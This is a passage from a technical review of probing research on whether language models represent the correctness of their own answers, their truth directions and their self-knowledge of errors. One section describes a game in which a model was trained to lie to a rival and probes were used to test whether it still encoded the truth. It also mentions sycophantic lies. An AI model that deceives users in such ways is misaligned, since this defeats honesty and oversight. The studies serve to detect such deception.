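Conflicts (B and C) made up 25% to 45% of the remaining answers, depending on the model and subject. Conflicts would probably be less common in ordinary use, because the study kept only questions on which the model was inconsistent. The models also differed in how often they answered "Yes". Qwen2.5-7B endorsed 84% of its mathematics answers, while Llama rejected 78% of its film answers.

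### Three directions and the rankings they predict

Let $\mu_A$ be the average hidden state of the answers in A, and so on. Lu defines three directions:

$$W_{\text{mixed}}=\mu_A-\mu_D$$

$$W_{\text{self}}=\tfrac12\,[(\mu_A-\mu_B)+(\mu_C-\mu_D)]$$

$$W_{\text{correct}}=\tfrac12\,[(\mu_A-\mu_C)+(\mu_B-\mu_D)]$$

The self-judgement direction comes from comparing endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed. The correctness direction comes from comparing right with wrong answers while holding self-judgement fixed. The mixed direction comes from varying both at once and equals the sum of the other two. An answer's score is the dot product of its hidden state with a direction.

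A score that follows correctness should rank right-but-rejected answers above wrong-but-endorsed ones, and a score that follows self-judgement should do the reverse. For the mixed direction, the formulas show which will win on average. Since $\mu_C-\mu_B=W_{\text{self}}-W_{\text{correct}}$, the average score in C exceeds the average score in B by

$$W_{\text{mixed}}\cdot(\mu_C-\mu_B)=\lVert W_{\text{self}}\rVert^2-\lVert W_{\text{correct}}\rVert^2$$

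Whenever the self-judgement direction is the longer of the two, the mixed direction therefore favours wrong answers that the model endorses. This was usually the case beyond the early layers.

Lu also tested the ordinary difference between the average states of all right and all wrong answers, because one could object that nobody trains a probe on A and D alone. This difference uses no self-judgement labels. When fitted on one subject and tested on the other, it ranked wrong-but-endorsed answers above right-but-rejected ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs from .567 to .874.

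The main experiment fitted the two separate directions on one subject and tested them on conflicts from the other, averaging over the middle-to-late layers:

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Self-judgement direction, AUROC for endorsement | Correctness direction, AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics → films | .750 | .300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → mathematics | .670 | .368 |
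| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics → films | .823 | .222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → mathematics | .572 | .434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Mathematics → films | .708 | .286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → mathematics | .781 | .215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Mathematics → films | .928 | .167 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Films → mathematics | .776 | .441 |

Every self-judgement direction did better than chance, and every correctness direction did worse, although for OLMo's last value the interval includes .5.

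The same directions gave similar results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and on a two-choice version of TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. For these tests, the study inserted each option's letter as if the model had chosen it, then asked the model to judge it. The AUROCs ranged from .544 to .823 for self-judgement and from .206 to .487 for correctness. Some of these tests are weak, since Llama rejected only 13 right answers on MMLU. The self-judgement direction stayed ahead in all 16 tests when the study replaced "Yes" and "No" with the letters X and Y and swapped the letters' meanings half the time, so a general tendency to say "Yes" is an unlikely explanation.

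### Conflicts are cases where the judgement failed

A model's self-judgement may express its internal estimate of correctness. If so, selecting cases where self-judgement and correctness conflict selects cases where that estimate was wrong. A below-chance ranking on these cases therefore does not show that the model has no such estimate.

Suppose a model's internal estimate for each answer has a mean of +.5 for right answers and −.5 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The model outputs "Yes" whenever the estimate is above zero. Over all answers, the estimate has an AUROC of .76 for correctness. On the conflicts its AUROC is 0, because every right-but-rejected answer has a negative estimate and every wrong-but-endorsed answer has a positive one. A useful estimate can therefore get the worst possible score on the conflict test.

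The same example reproduces the reversal of the correctness direction. The average estimates are 1.01 in A, −.64 in B, .64 in C and −1.01 in D. The average is .37 higher for right answers than for wrong ones when self-judgement is held fixed, and 1.65 higher for endorsed answers than for rejected ones when correctness is held fixed. The correctness and self-judgement directions point the same way along a single line, so both rank the conflict cases by self-judgement. A single signal would then look like two separate signals, one that transfers and one that reverses.

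The results for Qwen2.5-14B look very much like this. Among the conflicts, the correct answers are exactly the ones the model rejected, so subtracting an AUROC for correctness from 1 gives the AUROC for endorsement. Converted this way, the model's correctness direction detected endorsement as well as its self-judgement direction did, with AUROCs of .714 on films and .785 on mathematics, against .708 and .781. Lu summarises each test by the gap between its two AUROCs, but a large gap is not evidence of two signals. Two identical directions would have a gap of .50 if their AUROC was .75 for endorsement and therefore .25 for correctness.

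The transfer result rules out some simpler explanations. Mathematics problems and film casts share little content, so the common signal can't consist of cues about numbers or actors' names. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels gave much smaller gaps. Removing the linear effects of answer length and token probability did not eliminate the gap in any test.

Question difficulty needs separate treatment because the two kinds of conflict rarely come from the same question. For Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, only 63 of 2,307 questions had both a correct answer that the model rejected and a wrong answer that it endorsed. A score that was merely higher on familiar-looking questions could therefore rank the wrong answers the model endorsed above the correct ones it rejected. One of the two ways Lu addressed this was to fit the directions to differences between two answers to the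 same question, which cancels anything the answers share. The gaps barely changed, ranging from .130 to .748.

The other control is a regression on all four kinds of answer, with a separate constant for each question. It is more informative about the selection problem because it doesn't depend on conflicts alone. Correctness and self-judgement are each coded as −1 or +1. In the eight transfer tests, the correctness direction's score had a coefficient of .10 to .23 for correctness and .35 to .69 for self-judgement. A score that depended only on the yes-or-no verdict would have a correctness coefficient of zero. The score therefore contains some information about correctness that the verdict lacks, even though it ranks the conflicts worse than chance.

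A single fallible estimate would also produce that pattern, because a yes-or-no verdict does not record how far the estimate was from the threshold. The ratio of the correctness coefficient to the self-judgement coefficient is .22 in the invented example and ranges from .25 to .49 in the eight tests. A weaker relationship between the estimate and the verdict would raise this ratio.

These results are evidence against a second, better signal that is right where the model's judgement is wrong. If there were a strong signal of that kind, the correctness direction should have ranked the conflicts correctly, at least on new questions from the same subject. It did so in only one of eight cases, Llama on mathematics, with an AUROC of .693, and the same direction fell to .222 on films. The .693 is also hard to interpret, because the two kinds of conflict in Llama's mathematics set differed in length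 by 1.2 standard deviations.

The study does not establish what the model's self-judgement reflects. The model might endorse an answer because it has checked it, because the answer is fluent or familiar, or because it is committed to what it has just written. The directions are also simple differences between averages, and a trained classifier could find a correctness signal that these differences do not capture. A more direct test would compare right and wrong answers to the same question when the model's graded confidence in them is equal.

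### Truth and the prescribed answer

A probe meant to detect truth can also detect what the task requires the model to say instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a game in which the prompt gives a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A code that changes on every trial determines which letter stands for which value, so the probe can't succeed by predicting a particular letter.

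On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials gets identical labels whether it is meant to detect the truth or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing". On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the same probe score's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1.

The main test used Gemma-2-9B after training with rewards for playing the game, which made it lie on every rival trial. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of .006 for the true bit on rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, which shows that they still contained the bit. The first probe's score alone could wrongly suggest that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many training examples,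 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels.

Aliasing makes it uncertain what a probe measures, but the probe may still track truth. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes scored .815 and .969 for truth on rival trials. In a further test with Llama-3.1-8B, one probe was fitted on the prompt being tested and another on a reference prompt. Both were perfect on new ally trials with the tested prompt, but on the same rival trials their AUROCs for truth were .080 and .986, respectively. Ordinary validation on compliant examples had not revealed this difference.

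Campos and colleagues searched for the part of a hidden state that controls a model's verdict on code, but their search has a similar ambiguity. They trained it only on programs that the model had judged correctly, where "Yes" always goes with a working program and "No" with a faulty one. The fact that this part controls the verdict on those programs is therefore no reason to say that it represents correctness.

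Adding conflict cases to the training data solved the problem in the secret-bit game but not in Lu's study, where the correctness direction used all four kinds of answer and still failed on most conflicts. The methods differ, since Jayabahu trained logistic regressions, but the more important difference is probably that the game's prompt states the truth. When a model confidently endorses a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, its hidden state may not represent the right answer at all.

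Jayabahu also tested a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In Gemma, the probe trained on both kinds of trial was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, so the signal was not just a copy of a word in the prompt. However, no model reliably lied to rivals in this version, so it did not reproduce the main result.

A probe can accurately detect an error in the text without predicting whether the final answer will be wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic. In all five model set-ups, a probe distinguished corrupted from clean chains with an AUROC above .98. Among the corrupted chains, the same probe was close to chance at predicting which would end in a wrong final answer. A signal that appears after almost every inserted error varies little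 among corrupted chains, so it is of little use for predicting their outcomes.

### False answers that come from recall

A model may endorse a false answer because it recalled the answer from a real association in its training text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, a strong association that can produce either the true statement that he studied there or the false one that he was born there. For an obscure person, the model may produce a city with no such association behind it.

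To separate these errors, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual statements. They blocked each model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called a wrong answer associated if it depended on the name more than right answers did on average, and unassociated otherwise. Llama gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

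They trained and tested detectors on each type of error separately, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For Llama the AUROCs were:

| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | .93 | .69 |
| Probe on the subject's name | .91 | .65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | .92 | .58 |
| Token probability | .86 | .49 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | .87 | .48 |

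Subject popularity is a useful comparison because it does not involve hidden states. It detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, so much of the probes' success could come from detecting subjects the model has little information about. Associated errors were about 16% of Llama's errors, so a probe tested on all errors together would get most of its score from unassociated errors, which are easier to detect. Associated errors are likely to make up a larger share of errors in practice if users ask mostly about famous subjects. They were 14% of all answers about the most popular subjects, compared with 1% for the least popular.

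Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect recall rather than truth. They selected associated errors because these depend on the subject's name as strongly as right answers do, so detectors based on that dependence were bound to do badly. But the selection didn't use the last-token probe's output, and that probe's score also fell, from .93 to .69. That is still above chance, so recall doesn't account for everything the probe detected. Since the right and wrong answers concern different questions, some of the rest may reflect question difficulty.

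The study didn't collect the models' judgements of their own answers. The models would probably endorse many associated errors, which would connect this result with the conflicts in Lu's data, but this is a guess.

### General and specific truth directions

Other researchers have found directions that separate true from false statements across very different subjects. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which of two numbers is larger and tested them on translations from Spanish to English. Wording alone can't explain the transfer. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a classifier given only the words was right 49% of the time, while the published probes for models with 13 and 70 billion parameters were right 97% of the time.

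Whether a truth direction looks general depends partly on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes classified nearly all the original sentences correctly and nearly all the negated ones incorrectly. In the middle layers, they worked on both. The early probes had probably learned whether the city and country belonged together, which matches truth only in sentences without "not". For arithmetic and for counting over lists, probes could detect truth only in later layers. Probes also transferred less well as statements took more steps to check.

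Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Correctness Is a Direction* that models have separate directions for different kinds of correctness. They computed each direction as the average difference between right and wrong options on 50 questions from one test. In two of three small models, the directions for school science questions (ARC), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA were nearly at right angles to one another. Yet using the ARC direction to choose answers to related MMLU questions was 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than using the model's own probabilities. A right angle between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they detect different things.

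Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain why ordinary angles mislead. Hidden states vary along relatively few dimensions, and two probes can point different ways in the thousands of others without disagreeing about any real text. They therefore weight the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2}}$$

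The correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer (R² = .98). The ordinary angle between the probes was a much worse predictor (R² = .56). This is not very surprising, because each probe was nearly perfect on its own data, so another probe whose scores correlated with it was bound to do well on that data too.

One hypothesis is that a model has both general and specific truth directions, and that a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of the two. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They almost completely failed (AUROCs of about .55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the data sets together did well on each.

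Ying and colleagues take this last result as proof that general directions exist despite the failures of transfer. It does show that a failed transfer between two subjects can't rule out a direction that works for both. But they trained the joint probe on examples of every type of data they tested it on. With 8,192 numbers in each hidden state, one set of weights can combine several specific signals and succeed on every type, a possibility they also raise. Success on a type of truth left out of the training would be better evidence of a general direction.

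Even a fully general direction may track what the model accepts as true rather than what is correct. Most of the statements in these studies are simple enough for a large model to judge correctly, so the two kinds of direction would give nearly the same scores. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which found consistent truth directions only in more capable models, acknowledges that its probes may not measure "truth". The general directions in these studies could be the same kind of signal as the one that transferred between mathematics and films.

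One of the data sets in Ying and colleagues separates literal truth from what the user expects. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects a false statement, and the researchers label a true one as the lie. On these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths scored about .55, so they did not consistently track either.

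## Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can

A probe can detect a model's judgement of its own answers without detecting anything specific to that model. Models trained on similar text tend to fail the same questions, so another model might predict the failures just as well. To test whether Llama has privileged knowledge of its own errors, a researcher trains one probe on Llama's hidden states and another on Qwen's, gives both models the same questions, and uses each probe to predict which ones Llama will get wrong. If the probes do equally well, the signal is about the question. If the probe on Llama's states does better, Llama may have information about itself that Qwen lacks.

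Llama may also just be the stronger model, with states that represent any question in more useful detail. To rule this out, the researcher has to use both models' states to predict Qwen's errors too. If Llama is just stronger, its states would predict both models' errors better than Qwen's states would, whereas if the models have privileged knowledge, each model's states would better predict its own errors.

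Kadavath and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on their two models with different training data, A and B. They trained each model to predict its own success on trivia questions and also the other's. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, did the same with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B on MMLU questions. In both studies the predictor saw only the question. The AUROCs were:

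| Study | Model whose success is predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | A | .863 | .863 |
| Kadavath and colleagues | B | .872 | .846 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | .763 | .732 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Llama3-70B | .747 | .753 |

In both studies, models predicted their own errors better than other models did by an average of about .013, a lead small enough that it could be due to chance. Kadavath and colleagues called their result mixed but encouraging, while Xiao and colleagues concluded that models have little or no privileged information.

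Xiao and colleagues also showed the predictor the finished answer. Qwen then judged both models' answers better than Llama did, scoring .838 to Llama's .784 on Qwen's answers and .875 to .788 on Llama's. Qwen is more accurate on MMLU, so knowing the right answer apparently helped more than having written the answer being judged. In a further test without training, Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of errors for all five small models. When each predictor's average strength and each target's average predictability are subtracted from those results, the scores for models predicting their own errors are .007 lower than expected.

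Comparing a probe's predictions with human difficulty can't replace comparing them with predictions from another model's states. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) applied a probe to GPT-OSS-20B's states at the end of competition problems, before the model had written anything. The probe predicted the model's failures better than the problems' difficulty for school students did. A signal of what is hard for language models in general would produce the same result, and they did not test whether another model's states predicted the failures equally well.

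### Why agreement between models can hide an advantage

Ashuach and colleagues argue that earlier tests were bound to miss privileged knowledge because models are too often right or wrong on the same questions. Suppose two models each get half of the questions right, and on 80% of questions they are both right or both wrong. A signal that perfectly tracked the second model's correctness, with no separate information about the first, would still have an AUROC of .80 for the first model's correctness. On the 20% of questions where only one model is right, its AUROC would be 0. On those same questions, a signal that tracked only shared difficulty would have an AUROC near .5, and one that tracked the first model's own correctness would stay above .5.

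Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the disagreements separately. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two of math problems (MATH and GSM1K). For each model, they trained several probes to predict whether its answers were correct. Each probe was a logistic regression on the state at the last token of the question. One used the model's own states, and the others used the states of the other models and of an embedding model, which turns text into numbers but does not write answers.

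The probes were trained on all questions and tested only on the disagreements, where one model was right and the other wrong. If they had been trained only on disagreements, an outside probe could have scored well by predicting whether its own model was right and reversing the result.

The models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. The table shows the AUROC of the own-state probe minus that of the best probe on another model's states, averaged over layers. The data come from a version of the experiment that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

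| Questions | Model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Gemma-2-9B | +.017* | +.018* | +.021* |
| All | Llama-3.1-8B | +.002 | .000 | −.012 |
| All | Qwen2.5-7B | −.005 | −.010 | −.007 |
| All | Qwen3-32B | −.014 | −.010 | −.006 |
| Disagreements | Gemma-2-9B | +.023 | +.034* | +.025* |
| Disagreements | Llama-3.1-8B | +.032* | +.018* | +.020* |
| Disagreements | Qwen2.5-7B | +.016 | +.015* | +.015* |
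| Disagreements | Qwen3-32B | .000 | +.022* | +.015* |

On the full set of questions, Gemma was the only model whose own states predicted its errors better than another model's states did. Gemma's states were also usually the best outside predictor of the other models' errors, so its advantage probably reflects a stronger model. On the disagreements, nearly every model's own states had a small lead. In the main experiment, without Qwen3-32B, all nine leads were significant. The leads were larger at the best layer, up to .081 for Gemma on TriviaQA.

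Own-state probes had no such lead in mathematics. On the MATH disagreements, they did slightly worse than outside probes, by .004 to .011. On GSM1K, outside probes did much better for the three smaller models, by .090 to .145 at the best layer, but each pair of these models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems. The MATH result is firmer because each pair disagreed on more than 2,500 problems, more than in any of the factual sets.

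### How much the factual advantage amounts to

The paper describes the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that the own-state probe closed about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1, not that its AUROC was five points higher. The AUROCs themselves can be roughly worked out from the published percentages. On the disagreements, the own-state probes of the three smaller models scored only about .50 to .57 on factual questions. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the own-state probe fell from about .75 on all questions to .53 on the disagreements, and the best outside probe fell from about .73 to .50.

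These figures weaken one of the paper's arguments. Ashuach and colleagues reject the idea that the disagreements are just unusual questions that happen to suit own-state probes, because outside probes got much worse on them while own-state probes kept an advantage. But the own-state probes got worse by almost as much. The lead's consistency across models and question sets is better evidence that it is real.

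The own-state probe may also lead on the disagreements because its model's states contain information about that model's success. Or the other model's states may contain information about the other model's success, which misleads the outside probe where the two models disagree. Either way, one model's states contain information about its own success that the other's lack. But because the second explanation is possible, the lead need not come from the model whose errors the researcher is predicting.

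In the factual sets, the lead was absent in early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15 onward, which fits the idea that the lead comes from recall. Whether a model has stored a fact depends on its own training, so a different model reading the same question can't fully reproduce what the first model recalls. Much of the signal was still simple familiarity. With each question replaced by a list of its names and nouns, the own-state probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual sets.

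Mathematics may differ because the probe reads the model's state at the end of the question. A short factual answer depends largely on a lookup that has already happened by then, while a mathematics answer could depend on up to 2,048 tokens of working that the model has not yet written. The result therefore rules out the model having much privileged knowledge before the attempt, but can't rule it out afterwards.

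A model's particular weaknesses can also be predicted from outside, so information specific to a model is not necessarily privileged. On the MATH disagreements, probes for Gemma's correctness had an AUROC of about .66 whether they used Gemma's own states or another model's. A probe that uses another model's states and is trained on Gemma's record of right and wrong answers can evidently learn which kinds of problem Gemma fails and others solve.

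### The common factor in stated confidence

Moran and Whiting collected yes-or-no judgements from 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. These judgements allow a similar test of what models say. The six benchmarks covered factual recall (SQuAD, without its source passages), academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), contracts (LegalBench), mathematics (MATH and the harder Omni-MATH) and scientific code (SciCode).

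Ordinary correlations can understate agreement between yes-or-no answers. Suppose one model answers yes to 80 of 100 questions and another to 30, and all 30 are among the 80. The models could have ranked the questions identically and used different thresholds for answering yes, yet their answers correlate at only .33. A tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It assumes that each model has an underlying, normally distributed level of confidence and answers yes when this exceeds a threshold, then finds the correlation between those levels that would produce the observed counts. In this example, that correlation is 1. If only 24 of the 30 were among the 80, as expected by chance, it would be 0.

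Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying scales that could explain all these correlations. If the models shared one scale of difficulty, each with its own threshold, a single factor would be enough to explain them. The largest factor accounted for 55% of the variance on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro, well ahead of the second. The case for a single scale is weaker on LegalBench, where the two largest factors accounted for 36% and 31%. In mathematics and code the correlations fitted the method's assumptions badly, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

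Measures that don't involve asking the model also partly track how hard a problem is for other models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared one model's behaviour on competition mathematics with the share of other models that failed each problem. Even among problems that this model solved, its solutions were longer (a rank correlation of .54) and its sampled answers more varied (.44) when more of the others failed. Its uncertainty about individual tokens was much less closely related to their failures (.14).

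A single factor doesn't by itself count against self-knowledge. Models that knew their abilities perfectly would also produce one on SQuAD, because their actual successes there followed mostly one factor, which explained 68% of the variance. Moran and Whiting checked whether the two factors ranked questions alike. On SQuAD the rankings correlated at .59, but the correlation fell to .23 when they kept only questions on which between 10% and 90% of models were confident and between 10% and 90% were right. The same restriction lowered the correlation from .21 to zero on MATH and from .43 to .08 on Omni-MATH.

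Some of this drop is expected because the remaining questions vary less in difficulty. But those are the questions on which a confidence rating is most useful. The result also covers only the ranking that the models share, so it can't show whether an individual model's departures from that ranking help predict its own errors.

### Pairwise calibration

Moran and Whiting used pairwise calibration, which measures whether the more confident of two models is also the one that does better. For example, there might be 20 questions on which exactly one model is confident and exactly one is right, with each model confident on ten and right on ten. If the confident model is right on 12 of the 20, the measure, Kendall's τ-b, is .20. It would be 0 if the confident model were right on ten, and 1 if it were right on all 20. The full calculation also includes questions on which the models tie.

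The reasoning is the same as in the test with probes. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be 1 when each model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let $c_A$ and $c_B$ be their yes-or-no confidence. Written with covariances, which are simpler than τ-b, the comparison is

$$\mathrm{cov}(p_A-p_B,\,c_A-c_B)=[\mathrm{cov}(p_A,c_A)+\mathrm{cov}(p_B,c_B)]-[\mathrm{cov}(p_A,c_B)+\mathrm{cov}(p_B,c_A)]$$

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own success, and the second measures how well it predicts the other model's success. If B's confidence predicts A's success as well as A's own confidence does, and vice versa, the brackets cancel.

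The average τ-b was .037 on SQuAD and .025 on Omni-MATH. If there were no ties, .037 would mean that the more confident model did better about 52% of the time. Even this small advantage may not reflect knowledge of particular questions. Suppose that A can solve the easiest 70 of 100 questions and predicts success on only those, while B does the same with the easiest 40. Their τ-b is 1, although both rank the questions by difficulty in the same way and differ only in their cutoffs. Knowing one's general level is a kind of self-knowledge, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong beyond what the shared ranking gives. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the small positive values disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

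They also took one or two representative models per benchmark, asked each 20 times whether it was confident, and used the share of yeses to predict its success. The average yes-or-no judgement of all the models predicted success better in six of seven cases. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, for instance, the AUROC was .750 for the group and .622 for Haiku itself. This doesn't show that the models lack private information about themselves, because an average over 20 models is less noisy than one model's judgement and could predict better even if that model had some. A fairer test would measure whether adding the model's own confidence improves a prediction that already uses the group's.

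### Whether the two results conflict

The two studies appear to have found opposite patterns. Ashuach and colleagues found an own-model advantage on factual questions but not in mathematics. Moran and Whiting found no advantage on factual questions but an apparent one on MATH, a dataset that both studies used.

Both factual results are compatible with a weak private signal of factual recall that has almost no effect on what the model says. The hidden states gave an AUROC of only .53 on the disagreements, so a reply based on that signal would hardly ever differ from one based on shared difficulty. The methods also differed, since only the probes learned from labelled answers, and the models asked for their confidence could reply only yes or no. Most models in the probe study had 7 to 9 billion parameters, while most in the confidence study were far larger. Reading the hidden states and asking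 for confidence on the same questions, with the same models, would test this explanation directly.

Moran and Whiting give some evidence that models produce information that their yes-or-no answers don't reflect. They trained a simple classifier on surface features, such as length and the number of hedging words, of the question and of the reasoning a model wrote before giving its confidence. On three of the six benchmarks, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own repeated judgement. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on LegalBench, the classifier's AUROC was .788 and the model's was .474. But features of the question alone gave .662, so much of that lead didn't depend on the model's reasoning. They did not test whether another model's reasoning would have worked as well.

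### Whether attempting the problem counts as self-knowledge

The MATH exception has a different explanation. The average τ-b there was .072, and it did not shrink when the two models were equally accurate. But the effect came from pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason at length, where the median was .129. Pairs of the same type showed no significant effect. Mainly the reasoning models attempted the problems when asked about their confidence. Moran and Whiting identified these attempts with a rule requiring at least three of five signs, such as numbered steps or phrases like "which gives". They checked a sample by hand but had no labelled examples to measure the rule's accuracy.

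They don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without exercising it. This definition is reasonable for choosing a model before it attempts a problem, because a confidence judgement that requires solving the problem saves no work. But it is too narrow for the question of whether a model knows that an answer is wrong, because people also check answers by working them out again, and someone who finds an error that way knows about it.

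Still, predicting an error after attempting the problem is weak evidence of privileged knowledge. Anyone who read the working would have much the same information, and another capable model could make its own attempt. The lack of a significant effect between two reasoning models is also weak support for privileged knowledge. It is slightly surprising, since a model that has just failed a problem should have some information about its own chances, but two strong models may disagree on too few MATH problems to show the effect. A direct test would give the written attempt to a second model and check whether the second model predicts the first model's final answer as well as the first model does.

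### Predictions of a model's own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) made a similar comparison for behaviour. It asked 12 models how often they would do things such as give in to a user's pushback or break a company's rules, showed them the actual test questions, and correlated their predictions with measured rates. A model's predictions correlated at .27 with its own behaviour and at .25 with other models' behaviour. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking a model about itself. A separate model given a model's measured record on other conditions predicted that model's behaviour better than the model itself did with the same record (.28 against .19).

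Another study of behaviour suggests the opposite. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its answers help an outside model predict how the first will answer related questions. These explanations helped more than those written by models from other families, even stronger ones. The advantage might come partly from access to hidden reasoning, but it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason before answering. A model may draw on more specific information when it explains one answer than when it estimates how often it behaves in a certain way.

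Of these two results, only one of the nine tests in Blandfort and Pawar bears on whether answers are correct, and only partly. It asked models to predict their accuracy in each MMLU subject, which is a much coarser target than the correctness of a single answer. Their predictions correlated with their real accuracy at .43. The correlation was .40 when the question was about AI agents in general, and .62 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. Averaging again gives the group's prediction an advantage. Self-knowledge could also add little here, because only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to one model.

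## Stated confidence and decisions to keep or withdraw an answer

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right, and then chooses to keep all 100 answers. Ninety per cent of the kept answers are right, but this figure measures only the model's accuracy, not its judgement about which answers to keep. Because the model made the same choice every time, its choices give no information about which ten answers are wrong. The same would be true if it withdrew all 100. Psychologists call a fixed way of responding like this a response set. Clinical personality questionnaires contain validity scales that detect, for example, people who answer "true" to everything, and clinicians check these scales before interpreting the others.

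In *Before You Interpret the Profile*, Cacioli applied this idea to 20 models in April 2026. The data came from a battery of 524 questions on topics such as attention, learning and social cognition, which Cacioli had described earlier that month in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*. After each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it was right. Six indices, named after clinical scales, summarise these choices.

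| Index | What it counts |
|---|---|
| L | Share of wrong answers that the model keeps |
| K | Share of wrong answers that the model bets on |
| F | Share of answers withdrawn on questions where at least 85% of models keep theirs |
| Fp | Share of right answers that the model withdraws |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers that the model withdraws |
| TRIN | Share of all answers that get the model's more common choice, keep or withdraw |

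The AUROC of a keep-or-withdraw choice is (1 − RBS)/2. A model that keeps every answer and a model that withdraws every answer both have an RBS of 0, and so an AUROC of .5. L and Fp distinguish them, since L is 1 and Fp is 0 for the first model, and these values are reversed for the second.

### What the first checks showed

Cacioli tested the indices on eight artificial rules for keeping or withdrawing answers. The thresholds flagged the rules that kept every answer, withdrew every answer, kept a random half, or withdrew right answers more often than wrong ones. They passed a rule that kept every right answer and withdrew every wrong one, and a noisier rule that kept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. They also passed a rule that kept a random 80% of answers, which Cacioli counted as a correct result even though its choices didn't depend on whether an answer was right.

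The other successes are weak evidence because each policy is defined by how often it keeps right and wrong answers, and L and Fp estimate those two rates. The test could show that the thresholds worked as designed, but not that the indices measure anything a model knows about its answers.

The paper also offered correlations across the 20 models as evidence of validity. L correlated with K at .82, and F with Fp at .99, which it called strong convergent validity. L correlated with F at −.10, which it took as evidence of discriminant validity.

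By Campbell and Fiske's standard, the first two correlations are closer to reliability, because the methods are hardly independent. L and K come from two consecutive yes-or-no choices about the same wrong answer. Models rarely withdrew an answer and also bet on it, and only three did so on 3% or more of their right answers. So for most models, the bet largely repeated the first choice.

F and Fp both count withdrawals, and they count many of the same ones, because the questions on which nearly all models keep their answers are mostly questions that a given model gets right. DeepSeek-R1 also accounts for much of the .99 correlation. It scored 3.7 to 4.0 standard deviations above the average on the indices of excessive withdrawal, so it alone contributes roughly .7 to .8 of the correlation. The overlap between the two indices would probably keep the correlation high without R1, but neither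 the overlap nor one extreme model shows convergence between methods.

L and F should have a clear negative correlation, because a model that is generally ready to keep its answers will keep more of the wrong ones and withdraw fewer of the right ones. The correlation of only −.10 was therefore a sign that something was wrong with the data, although it had looked better because L and F are meant to capture opposite faults.

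### The corrected results

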